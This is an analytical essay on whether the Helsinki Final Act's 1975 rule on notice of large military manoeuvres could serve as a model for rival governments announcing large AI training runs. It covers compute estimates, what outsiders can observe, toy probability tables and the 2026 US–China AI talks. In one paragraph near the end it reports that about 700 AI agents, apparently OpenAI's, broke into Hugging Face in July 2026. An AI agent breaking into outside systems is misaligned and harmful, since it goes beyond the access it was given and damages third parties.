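# Voluntary Notification under the 1975 Helsinki Final Act as a Model for Transparency about Large AI Training Runs

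## The 1975 notification rule and the training runs it is compared with

The leaders of thirty-three European states, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act on 1 August 1975, at the end of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Most of the Act deals with frontiers, trade and human rights, but in a short part on armies each state promised to tell all the others about large military manoeuvres (exercises in the field), normally at least 21 days ahead, and to invite observers when it chose. The promise was politically binding, meaning that governments expected one another to keep it, but it did not have the force of a treaty and no inspectors checked compliance. Diplomats call such a step a confidence-building measure because it makes one state's activities more predictable to the rest without limiting anyone's forces.

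Rival governments know little about one another's training of the most capable AI systems. Under a promise modelled on the Helsinki Final Act, they would tell each other about the largest training runs in advance. Whether that could work depends on how closely a training run resembles a military manoeuvre in the features that mattered to the 1975 rule: size, starting date, who conducts it and what others can see of it.

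### Why European states feared large exercises

For most of its duration, a large military exercise looks much like preparation for war. Reservists report for duty, fuel and ammunition go forward, and divisions gather near a frontier. The army can then attack with little further warning, and even a government that doesn't intend to attack can use the exercise to frighten a neighbour. Europeans had seen both happen in Czechoslovakia in 1968, as the CIA's *Strategic Warning and The Role of Intelligence* recounts. In May, when a reforming communist government was in power in Prague, Soviet troops in Poland moved towards the Czechoslovak border, and American analysts thought the move was intimidation meant to slow the reforms. From June, the Soviet Union and its allies ran a series of exercises that hid a real build-up. For a supply and transport exercise from 23 July to 10 August, they recalled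 reservists, took vehicles from the civilian economy and mobilised forces from Latvia to Ukraine. An air-defence exercise ended on 20 August, and that night about 250,000 troops began the invasion. Back in June, the CIA (1968) reported, the Czechoslovak Defence Ministry was issuing repeated press statements to calm fears that an exercise would be used as cover for intervention.

NATO's *Draft Study on Confidence Building Measures* (1979) says that when the allies began preparing for the CSCE in 1972, they saw two main sources of instability in Europe: the Soviet tendency to put military pressure on other states, and the ambiguity of Soviet military activity. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the CSCE, emphasises the second. He writes that states worried recurrent large exercises could turn into surprise attacks or into preparations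 for a big offensive at short notice.

### The terms of 1975

The rule takes up a few paragraphs of the CSCE's *Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe Final Act* (1975). Its terms were these:

| Matter | Term | Verb in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, with amphibious and airborne troops in the count | "will" |
| Timing | 21 days or more before the start; for a manoeuvre arranged later than that, the earliest opportunity before the start | "will" |
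| Content | Name, if any; general purpose; states involved; types and numerical strength of the forces; area; estimated time-frame | "will" (further detail "if possible") |
| Area | The territory in Europe of any participating state, with adjoining sea and air space; for a state extending beyond Europe, only a zone within 250 km of its frontier with another European participant | "will" inside the area |
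| Smaller manoeuvres | Optional notice, with special regard for states near the area | "may" |
| Movements of forces from one place to another | Optional notice, at each state's own discretion | "may" |
| Observers | By invitation, state to state; the host decides how many come and on what conditions | "will", but "voluntarily" |

The verbs in the last column largely determined how firmly states were committed to each measure. States "will" give notice of large manoeuvres and "may" give notice of movements, although the preamble puts even the first on "a voluntary basis". Kosaka (2026), in *From Confidence-Building Measures to Arms Control and Disarmament in the Helsinki Process*, calls notice of large manoeuvres the only mandatory measure, which fits the verb better than the preamble.

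The threshold above which an activity needed notice was a number of people. As Richter points out in his account for the OSCE, the Final Act had no threshold for tanks, guns or other equipment. A single number is easy to understand, but it ignores whatever else makes a force dangerous. The drafters partly addressed this by adding that states "can also" give notice of a smaller combined manoeuvre if it brought land forces together with significant numbers of amphibious or airborne troops, the sort of units an attacker would want in front.

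Geographic limits narrowed the rule much further. The 250-kilometre zone excluded Siberia, as Kosaka notes, but also Moscow and most of European Russia. Within the zone, a state did not have to give notice where the area also bordered a non-European country outside the conference. This exempted the Soviet Union from giving notice in parts of the Caucasus near Iran. Even so, according to NATO's study, in September 1978 it announced a major manoeuvre in the Caucasus that lay outside the area where the Final Act called for notice.

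The Final Act distinguished troop movements from manoeuvres and made notice of movements optional. The Soviet troops who headed for the Czechoslovak border in May 1968 were not holding an exercise, as far as the CIA's account shows. Had the Final Act existed then, it would have left notice of their move to Soviet discretion. NATO officials found that by February 1979 no state had announced a major movement as such, though some NATO notices of manoeuvres included information on related troop movements.

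The smaller European states pressed for these measures harder than the superpowers did, as American officials noted in a briefing paper dated a week before the summit opened, the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE)* (1975). The arms-control analyst Darilek explains in *East–West Confidence-Building* that the neutral and non-aligned states resented having no seat at the Vienna talks, where NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating troop reductions by themselves. They therefore insisted that the security part of the CSCE contain more than declarations of principle. In a Yugoslav account, the OSCE's *The Making of the Helsinki Final Act*, this group at first mediated between the two blocs and later made its own proposals, including one on confidence-building measures.

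The superpowers bargained for weaker measures. The Soviet Union had wanted the conference chiefly to establish the principle that frontiers were inviolable, and would have preferred to keep specific military measures off the agenda, but it came to accept them as a concession. According to *CSCE/CBM's* (1977), a secret US State Department background paper for the NATO allies, when other delegations proposed 60 days' notice of major manoeuvres, Soviet negotiators answered that 5 would be adequate. The agreed figure of 21 days was much closer to the Soviet proposal. The Americans, too, were reluctant to include military movements, though at one stage of the talks every other NATO ally supported doing so.

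The same US State Department paper offers one piece of evidence against the small-state account. It describes the measures as "essentially an American invention" and says that Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrongly claimed them as a Soviet one in 1976. The American claim has some support, since NATO's study traces proposals for notice of manoeuvres back to the 1960s and cites an American paper of 1962. But the United States could have had the idea first and still pushed for it only weakly later. The NATO allies as a whole also chose to leave out any restrictions on military activity, which some other states at the conference proposed. On balance, the small-state account of the negotiation holds up, although the small states were working with an idea that Washington had circulated years before.

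### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date. It is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out random, and developers adjust them in stages through a computation called training.

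The first stage is pre-training. Engineers gather an enormous body of text and computer code, usually with images and other material, and cut it into short fragments called tokens. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens and can keep thousands of specialised chips working in sync for weeks or months. A developer normally makes many small trial runs first and extrapolates from them to choose the design of the large one. The developer therefore has a fair idea of the large run's size and cost before it begins, and can usually give an approximate figure in advance, much as a general staff can for a military exercise.

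A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, so developers post-train it to make it useful. They first train it on examples of good answers. Then they apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Post-training used to take a small part of the computing, but its share has grown since about 2024, when developers found that long reinforcement learning on hard problems made models markedly better at reasoning. It also has no natural end. A company can put one pre-trained model through several rounds of post-training over many months and release a new product after each.

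The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's staff use the model to write code or run experiments, sometimes for the next model. This may begin well before the public has heard of the system. The company may then release the model, which is called external deployment. It may keep the weights on its own computers and offer the model in an application or sell access to it over the internet. Or it may publish the weights, after which anyone with enough hardware can run the model and nobody can recall it.

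The Final Act's 21-day notice period is counted back from the day a manoeuvre starts. For a frontier model, notice could be tied to the start of pre-training, the start of a large round of reinforcement learning, the first use inside the company, or the release, and these dates can be many months apart. A notice before pre-training would come earliest, but it would describe a system whose abilities nobody yet knows. Those abilities are much better known by the time of release, but the company may already have been using them for some time.

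### How much computing a training run takes

The nearest thing to a head count of troops is a count of arithmetic. One operation on two numbers, an addition or a multiplication, is one FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the total over a whole run is the usual measure of its size. For pre-training there is a rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four more to work out the corrections. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. A model with a trillion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or 10²⁶ FLOP, which some American lawmakers have used as a legal threshold.

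How long that takes depends on the number of chips and on how fast each one works in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip that came out in 2022, can in principle do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable figure. For 100,000 such chips:

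- operations per second: 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹
- seconds needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million
- days needed: 2.5 million ÷ 86,400 ≈ 29

A cluster of 100,000 chips is no longer exceptional. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its September 2026 list *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, ranked Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, first among operating sites, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws between 1.4 and 2 kilowatts, the site could power between 470,000 and 680,000 chips. At the chip speed assumed above, 20,000 chips would take nearly five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, while half a million would take less than six days. Newer chips are faster and would take less time.

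About 138,000 of these chips would complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 21 days, the same length as the 1975 notice period, and a larger number would finish sooner. Developers could still give three weeks' notice, because the period comes before the run starts and they plan large runs well ahead. But other states might have only a few days to observe the run, even if they knew where to look. The calculation also assumes that the whole cluster works on one run, which can't be determined from a site's power figure.

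### Who trains these models, and what outsiders can see

Private companies train most frontier models, and most of those companies are in the United States (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or China (including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu). The governments that signed the Final Act in 1975 promised to announce what their own armies would do. A government that made a similar promise about AI would usually be announcing a company's plans, and would first have to find out what they were.

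Military exercises and training runs also differ in visibility. NATO's study records that when the allies chose which measures to propose for the CSCE, they looked for ones whose observance they could check without onerous verification. A field exercise of 25,000 soldiers met that requirement well because it happens mostly outdoors, fills roads and railways, and produces a great deal of radio traffic. In 1968 the Western powers could follow the Soviet build-up with aircraft, listening posts and military missions in East Germany. The film from their one photographic satellite in orbit came back only after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, but the CIA's historians conclude that there was ample intelligence of a mobilisation by the end of July. Analysts could not see whether the Soviet leaders would order the invasion, and for most of that time the leaders had not decided.

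With AI, outsiders can see the equipment but not what it is being used for. Satellite pictures show a large data centre's halls, cooling plant and electrical substations, often from the first months of construction, and in the United States building permits and electricity contracts provide more detail. Chip makers' accounts and customs records give some idea of who is buying chips and how many, though smuggling and purchases through third countries make them less reliable for China. An analyst can use these sources to estimate roughly how much computing power a company or country has.

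The estimate does not cover what the chips are doing. A data center looks much the same from the road or from orbit whether it is pre-training a new model, running thousands of small experiments, or answering customers' questions. A developer may rent chips in another company's building, so knowing who owns the site is of little help in identifying who is using them. It may also spread one run over several sites. The cluster's operator knows how many chips each job is using and for how long, but a foreign government usually does not. Most of the leading American developers have also stopped publishing how much computing went into their models, and outsiders' estimates tend to come after release, when a notice would no longer be useful.

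An announcement of a training run would therefore give a rival more information that it could not easily get elsewhere than an announcement of a manoeuvre did in 1975. For the same reason, the rival would find it harder to check whether the announcement was true or to detect an unannounced run. Would a rule like the 1975 one, with a size threshold, a few weeks' warning, a short list of facts and no inspectors, work for training runs?

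## Why advance notice might reduce danger between rivals

Anyone who wants governments to announce training runs to one another, as the signatories of 1975 announced manoeuvres, has to defend five claims:

1. A government can mistake a rival's large but harmless activity for a hostile one.
2. The mistake can lead it to do something dangerous.
3. If states routinely announce their harmless activities, others learn to recognise them, and an unannounced one becomes a warning.
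4. This works between states that do not trust each other and allow no inspection.
5. Training runs resemble manoeuvres in the respects that make the other claims true.

Europe's experience in the Cold War supports every point on this list reasonably well except the comparison with training runs, which has most of the problems.

### Exercises that looked like something else

Twice a year the Soviet Union replaced some of the conscripts in its forces in Eastern Europe, mostly by air. Blackwill and Legro (1989), in *Constraining Ground Force Exercises of NATO and the Warsaw Pact*, put the number at about 125,000 and the duration at three to four weeks or more. Western analysts sometimes couldn't tell quickly whether the outgoing soldiers had left. If they stayed, Soviet strength near the frontier would rise, and if the newcomers were trained troops instead of recruits, those forces could attack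 with little warning. NATO's movements were no easier for the Warsaw Pact to interpret. In an exercise called REFORGER, the United States regularly flew between 17,000 and 35,000 soldiers to Europe, where they collected weapons from depots, loaded fuel and ammunition, and travelled to their wartime positions in West Germany.

Such ambiguity was common, but clear cases of a rival mistaking a harmless exercise for an attack are harder to find. In the best-documented European cases, the neighbours were right to be afraid. Besides Czechoslovakia in 1968, Blackwill and Legro cite the Berlin crisis of 1961, when Soviet troops held large exercises in East Germany, and the Polish crisis of 1980–81, when the Soviet Union and its allies held exercises around Poland during its political turmoil. Moscow was using these exercises to apply pressure. The usual example of a real misreading is Able Archer,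 a NATO exercise of November 1983 in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet forces went on higher alert, and historians still dispute how seriously the Soviet leaders took the danger. The Final Act did not call for notice of Able Archer because few troops were in the field.

Misreading a rival's actions can be deadly. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites the American cruiser Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. Between armies, the danger usually builds more slowly. A government that sees troops gathering across its border can wait, and perhaps lose its chance to prepare, or it can call up reservists and move its own troops forward. The other government then sees a build-up and faces the same choice, even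 if neither wants a war.

There is less experience to draw on with AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it had reportedly trained for under $6 million. A week later the chip maker Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). Investors had evidently not expected such a model from a Chinese laboratory at that price. They could only sell shares, but a government that got the same surprise could tighten export controls, tell its own laboratories to hurry or attack the rival's computers.

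Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre describe a similar danger among armed forces in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. States that expect their rivals to field AI systems first may cut their own testing short to keep up, which helps bring about the hasty deployment they feared.

### What an announcement changes

According to Darilek, the theory behind the 1975 measures was that greater openness reduces suspicion, which leads to fewer miscalculations and makes war less likely. Simply giving notice of an activity that looks threatening tends to lower the other side's anxiety. Critics at the time questioned whether it should, since an attacker could announce the exercise from which it meant to attack and even invite observers.

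Some invented numbers help show when notice should calm a rival and when it should not. Suppose a government has discovered 100 large training runs in a rival country by its own means. It believes that 10 have a hostile purpose that the rival is hiding, such as training a model to break into the government's power grid, and that the other 90 are benign. If it knows nothing else about a particular run, it should put the chance of a hostile purpose at 10%. Now suppose the rival announces 90% of its benign runs and 50% of its hostile ones.

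| | Announced | Not announced |
|---|---|---|
| Benign runs (90) | 81 | 9 |
| Hostile runs (10) | 5 | 5 |
| Hostile share | 5 of 86, about 6% | 5 of 14, about 36% |

An announcement lowers the chance that a run has a hostile purpose from 10% to about 6%, while the lack of one raises it to about 36%. A missing announcement is therefore stronger evidence of a run's purpose than an announcement is. But nearly two-thirds of unannounced runs are still benign, so a government that treated every one as preparation for an attack would usually be wrong.

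Next, suppose that the rival also announces only half of its benign runs. Of the 50 announced runs, 5 are hostile, and so are 5 of the 50 unannounced ones. A run has a 10% chance of being hostile either way, so the other government learns nothing from whether a notice arrived, even if every notice is truthful. How much a missing notice reveals depends on how much more often hostile runs go unannounced than benign ones. If the rival announced 70% of its benign runs, a missing notice would raise the chance of a hostile purpose only to about 16%. If it announced 99%, the chance would rise to about 85%.

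When states can choose whether to give notice, they announce fewer of their benign activities, which makes silence less useful as a warning. Under the Final Act, silence was a better warning for large manoeuvres than for small ones. In 1979 NATO officials found that states had announced every manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops since Helsinki, so an unannounced one would have stood out. Notice of smaller manoeuvres was optional. NATO countries had announced fifteen of these and the Warsaw Pact two, both Hungarian, while Switzerland had declared that it would not announce any, for security reasons. An unannounced Swiss exercise of 20,000 soldiers would therefore have given Switzerland's neighbours no cause for alarm.

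Reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention has had the same problem. Member states are supposed to exchange forms about relevant research and facilities. Puscas writes that they have done so rarely and inconsistently, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the larger obstacle. Because forms are so often missing for other reasons, a missing form is poor evidence of a secret weapons programme.

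Changing the table's other row illustrates the critics' worry about false confidence. If the rival also announces 90% of its hostile runs, then 9 of the 90 announced runs are hostile, and the announcement should not reassure anyone. Darilek concludes that the first generation of measures could not solve this problem. A government risks little by lying in a notice unless others can check it against the facts.

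The example also assumes that the observing government has already found the run. When it hasn't, it cannot tell an unannounced run from no run at all. It is also likely to miss the worst cases, since a state will take more trouble to hide a hostile project than a commercial one. Suppose the 100 runs are all those the rival has carried out, discovered or not, and that it again announces 90% of its benign runs and 50% of its hostile ones. If the observer finds 40% of the unannounced benign runs and 10% of the unannounced hostile ones, it will find on average 3.6 benign runs for every 0.5 hostile. The chance that an unannounced run it discovers is hostile is then about 12%, compared with 36% when it had found every run. The lack of a notice is still informative, because if the rival announced nothing and the detection rates were the same, only 1 in 37 of the discovered runs, or about 3%, would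 be hostile. But the observer would miss 90% of the unannounced hostile runs. In 1975 governments could rely on aircraft and listening posts to detect large manoeuvres, but they have nothing as dependable for training runs.

### Trust, inspection and the cost of a threat

The 1975 rule required no inspectors and only limited trust. A government did not have to believe a notice, because it could check the notice against what its own analysts saw. It did have to believe that the sender's officials reliably announced harmless manoeuvres, but it could learn this from experience without thinking any better of the sender's motives.

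Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian scholar and defence official who later became defence minister, gave a reason for the measures that depends even less on trust. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto 2025) quotes a 1983 definition in which Holst described confidence-building as belief in the trustworthiness of other states' announced intentions. But he thought the main practical effect of the measures was to make exercises harder to use for intimidation. A government that wanted to frighten a neighbour with a large exercise had to either announce it three weeks ahead, with an innocent-sounding purpose, or break a promise its leader had signed in public, and either way other governments had something definite to complain about.

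NATO's aims fit Holst's account well. NATO officials described the measures as essentially political and to some extent psychological, and treated their specific military objectives as secondary. The allies hoped the measures would strengthen the independence of the East European and some neutral countries, which were the most exposed to Soviet pressure. The officials thought the measures could probably do little to resolve a crisis directly.

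Soviet pressure on Poland suggests that the notification rule did little to deter intimidation. Darilek writes that in 1981 the Soviet Union misused the confidence-building measures for intimidation, staging large exercises near the Polish border while reformers were threatening to topple the government. The Final Act may have made the exercises more embarrassing for Moscow, but it did not prevent them. An attacker could also obey the 1975 rule at little risk. Darilek thinks the stricter European measures of later years, which added inspection, would have forced an attacker either to obey the rules and risk exposure or to break them and lose surprise.

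Holst's argument is of little use for AI. Soldiers near a border threaten a particular neighbour, who can see and count them, whereas a training run isn't aimed at anyone and foreigners can hardly see it. A government that wanted to frighten a rival would therefore do better to show off the finished model. Advance notice of training runs has to be justified mainly by its effect on what rivals believe, and the European evidence for that effect is thinner.

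### Exercises end, but models remain

A military exercise gives an army practice in moving, supplying and commanding large forces, but leaves it with no more soldiers or tanks than before. A training run produces a new model, which its owner can copy and use at once. Dodge and Hochberg cite the American company Anthropic, which disclosed in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. That disclosure does not show, as they claim, that a private firm can now outdo states in offensive cyber capability. Still, any foreign defence ministry would want to know who had such a model and who would have the next one.

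A truthful notice that troops are only holding an exercise reassures a neighbour who fears an attack, but notice that training starts in three weeks confirms the fears of a rival worried about a more capable model. The nearest military equivalent would be notice that a new weapon was going into production, which the Final Act did not require. Notice of a training run could still reassure a rival on lesser points, such as that the run was for a company's ordinary successor to its last model, or that it was not ten times larger than the previous one.

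Whether such notices would speed up a race depends on what the rival believed beforehand. A government that learns a run is smaller or later than it expected has some reason to relax, while one that learns a run is larger or earlier has reason to hurry. Accurate notices might reassure more often than they alarm, because governments that know little about a rival often plan for the worst, but there is no guarantee of this. Public claims about AI also tend to be grand. In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion computing project, but Dodge and Hochberg write that actual investment has fallen well behind. A rival that planned against the headline figure would have overestimated what was being built, and an official notice could have given it a more accurate figure.

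However, AI companies watch their competitors closely, and one that learned of a large run abroad might shorten its own safety tests to release first, much as Horowitz and Scharre fear that armed forces will do. Armies that received three weeks' warning of a manoeuvre had no comparable reason to rush, since they gained nothing by holding their own exercise sooner.

A more serious objection is that notice might invite sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals, because it might come to dominate them or lose control of the system. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop it. They could start by spying, then sabotage the training run with covert cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centre. Since each side knows that the others can do this,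 each should hesitate to make a bid for dominance. The paper calls this balance "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

If rival governments are willing to sabotage each other's AI training runs, a government that announces a run gives them a date to prepare for. An intruder who altered the run's data or code might ruin weeks of work before anyone noticed. The 1975 negotiators did not have this problem, because 25,000 armed soldiers can defend themselves. But the theory that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace also supports giving notice, because the threat works only if governments can distinguish a bid for dominance from the development of the next commercial product. If they can't, they may attack an ordinary run or ignore a dangerous one. Notices might at least help them leave the ordinary runs alone.

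Critics of the theory doubt that governments can make this distinction. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states cannot observe one another's progress reliably enough, so they could miss a real threat or attack by mistake. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), question whether a state could count on sabotage to stop a rival, and warn that threatening it could make the competition less stable. Notice would provide only part of the information Arnold finds lacking. Developers of ordinary products would have little reason to hide their runs, but a state making a secret bid for dominance would not give notice, and its failure to do so would help other states only if they discovered the run.

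Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They are writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and argue that AI is not a class of weapons. It is a general-purpose technology, and states compete in it through chips, factories, skilled people and electricity. To treat it with the methods of arms control, which count weapons and cap their number, is in their words a "category error". The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change. They would have the United States and its allies deny China the inputs instead of negotiating. (The two disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the part of the essay that contains this argument, working from a conversation with one of them.)

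Their main point does not apply to the 1975 rule, which neither counted nor capped weapons. But two of their supporting points do count against notice. The first is that a single training run can produce a model with both benign and hostile uses, whereas the invented example treats each run as one or the other. The model's owner may not decide on the hostile use until much later. A military exercise could also change its purpose, as Czechoslovakia found, but only while the troops were still assembled.

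The other point is that compliance may be unequal. Dodge and Hochberg expect American companies to obey whatever their government signs, and the Chinese authorities to sign and then cheat. Horowitz and Scharre argue more mildly in the CNAS report that democracies are more likely to keep their agreements, partly because their own officials check that they do. To adapt the earlier numbers, suppose that the United States announces 90% of its benign runs and 50% of its hostile ones, while China announces half of each. Beijing could then learn a good deal from American silence, while Washington would learn nothing from Chinese silence. Dodge and Hochberg support their prediction with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of arms-control treaties. The 1975 rule is a partial counterexample, since by 1979 the Soviet Union had announced all of its large manoeuvres under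 a promise that no court could enforce. However, Western intelligence would probably have seen those exercises anyway, which would not be true of a hidden training run.

Notice of a training run could correct a rival's exaggerated ideas about its size, timing or sponsor, but it could not show that the resulting model would be harmless.

### What others have proposed for AI

Specialists have been proposing confidence-building measures for AI for some years, and the proposals differ mainly in whether they concern weapons or the general-purpose models that companies build. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report, which is about armed forces, covers talks between academics and between militaries, a code of conduct, shared testing standards, visible markings on autonomous weapons, areas closed to such weapons, and strict human control over nuclear launches. Horowitz and Scharre offer these as ideas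 for further study without specifically advocating any of them.

Horowitz and Scharre come closest to the 1975 rule with their "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships that met at sea. The new agreement could include an exchange of information about possible deployments of autonomous systems in disputed areas. Horowitz and Scharre like rules of this kind because other states can see how a drone behaves even when they cannot examine its code. A training run has no such behaviour for other states to watch.

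Two years later, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California ran a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Participants came from AI companies, universities, research institutes and elsewhere. Shoker and colleagues report that they recommended crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing documents on what each system can and cannot do, labeling AI-generated content, joint exercises, and sharing data sets and tests, all of which companies or governments could carry out. Most of these measures concern models that already exist. One reason may be that, as Shoker and colleagues point out, developers often discover what a model can do only when they test it after training. That would also limit what they could truthfully put in a notice beforehand.

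UNIDIR asked governments directly. At a closed workshop in late May 2024, delegates from all of the UN's regional groups scored ten suggested measures, several of which had two versions. They gave each version a mark from 1 to 4 for how acceptable it was politically and another for how much good it would do. These are some of the averages that Puscas reports:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
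|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI-enabled weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a new international mechanism for AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
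| Set up a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas warns that the results are only illustrative and that a larger group of states might have answered differently. The delegates were most willing to accept writing a national strategy, which each state can do alone and which reveals little. On legal reviews of weapons, they preferred paying to train other countries' reviewers, which scored 3.3 for acceptability, to publishing how their own reviews worked. UNIDIR did not ask them about notice of training runs, but such a notice would reveal more than most of these measures, so their answers give some reason to expect reluctance.

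Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, starts from the Vienna Document, the current successor to the Helsinki measures. He thinks the war in Ukraine makes an update unlikely soon, but that states could borrow from the document voluntarily. He recommends that they exchange information on military AI budgets, research and doctrine, explain accidents involving AI, and demonstrate new AI-equipped weapons to one another. He does not recommend the document's provisions on observing military activities, which he expects states to find too sensitive. He considers only AI that performs specific tasks in equipment such as tanks and combat aircraft, not frontier models.

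His comparison with cyber operations is discouraging for advance notice between rivals. He reports research finding that like-minded states are more open to announcing their military cyber exercises and letting others observe them. States that distrust each other are more likely to exchange general information, such as their doctrines and how they organise their cyber forces.

None of these four proposals would have governments tell one another about large training runs before they start. Someone may have suggested this elsewhere, but it does not appear in the work on confidence-building measures where one would most expect to find it. Three of the proposals deal mainly with military AI or broad exchanges between governments. The OpenAI–Berkeley list covers the right kind of model, but none of its measures would give notice of a model before its developer trains it.

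## Advance notice, incident warnings and launch notices

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI incidents that have already happened. Some journalists compared it to the Cold War hotline, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called his proposal a notification system. Either name could wrongly suggest that the two governments had begun to move towards announcing training runs, which would require something quite different of the sender.

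### Notices, warnings, hotlines and limits

| Arrangement | What the sender must know | When it must act | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Its own plans, or those of its companies | Before the activity starts | The size, timing and stated purpose of something rivals may not know about |
| Incident warning | That something has gone wrong and could affect others | As soon as possible after the failure | A failure, and perhaps a weakness that an enemy could use |
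| Hotline | Whom to call | Whenever it chooses | Nothing until somebody uses it |
| Limit | How much it has, or does, of whatever the limit covers | For as long as the limit applies | The freedom to do more |

A hotline gives governments a way to talk, but it does not guarantee that either side will send a warning or answer one. When the United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, neither promised to send any particular message over it. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

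The sender of an incident warning may not have the necessary information in time. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and by then Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, the American government could not have told Beijing whose they were for at least a week, however good the communication link between the two governments. Advance notice is easier in this respect because developers plan large training runs well ahead.

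Advance notice, unlike a limit, does not require a state to give anything up. Under the Final Act, a government could hold as many large manoeuvres as it liked, provided it announced them. A government that rejects every restriction on AI could therefore accept advance notice without contradicting itself, though it might worry that the notices would later help others draft restrictions.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

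American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Biden and Xi had arranged six months earlier. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems, and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on their country's AI industry, chiefly export controls on chips, and wanted the United Nations to lead in governing the technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden. Neither government has fully explained why, but each had come with a grievance on which the other did not intend to give way. The two presidents did agree in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, cites that agreement as a precedent in its coverage of the 2026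 talks.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, and the South China Morning Post reported that China had confirmed a formal dialogue would follow. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York in September. A commerce ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that it was officially part of the two countries' trade talks. Bessent told reporters on 20 September that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not describe how it would work.

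A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and the two governments then published what they had agreed. The American text appeared in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both versions, which are short and almost identical. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council used "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and the State Council "in" November.

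Bessent added some detail on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, he described the channel as direct and still in preparation, and said either side could use it to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is the closest either government has come to discussing models before they reach the public, but the exchange would cover testing methods, and neither side would have to tell the other about a particular forthcoming model.

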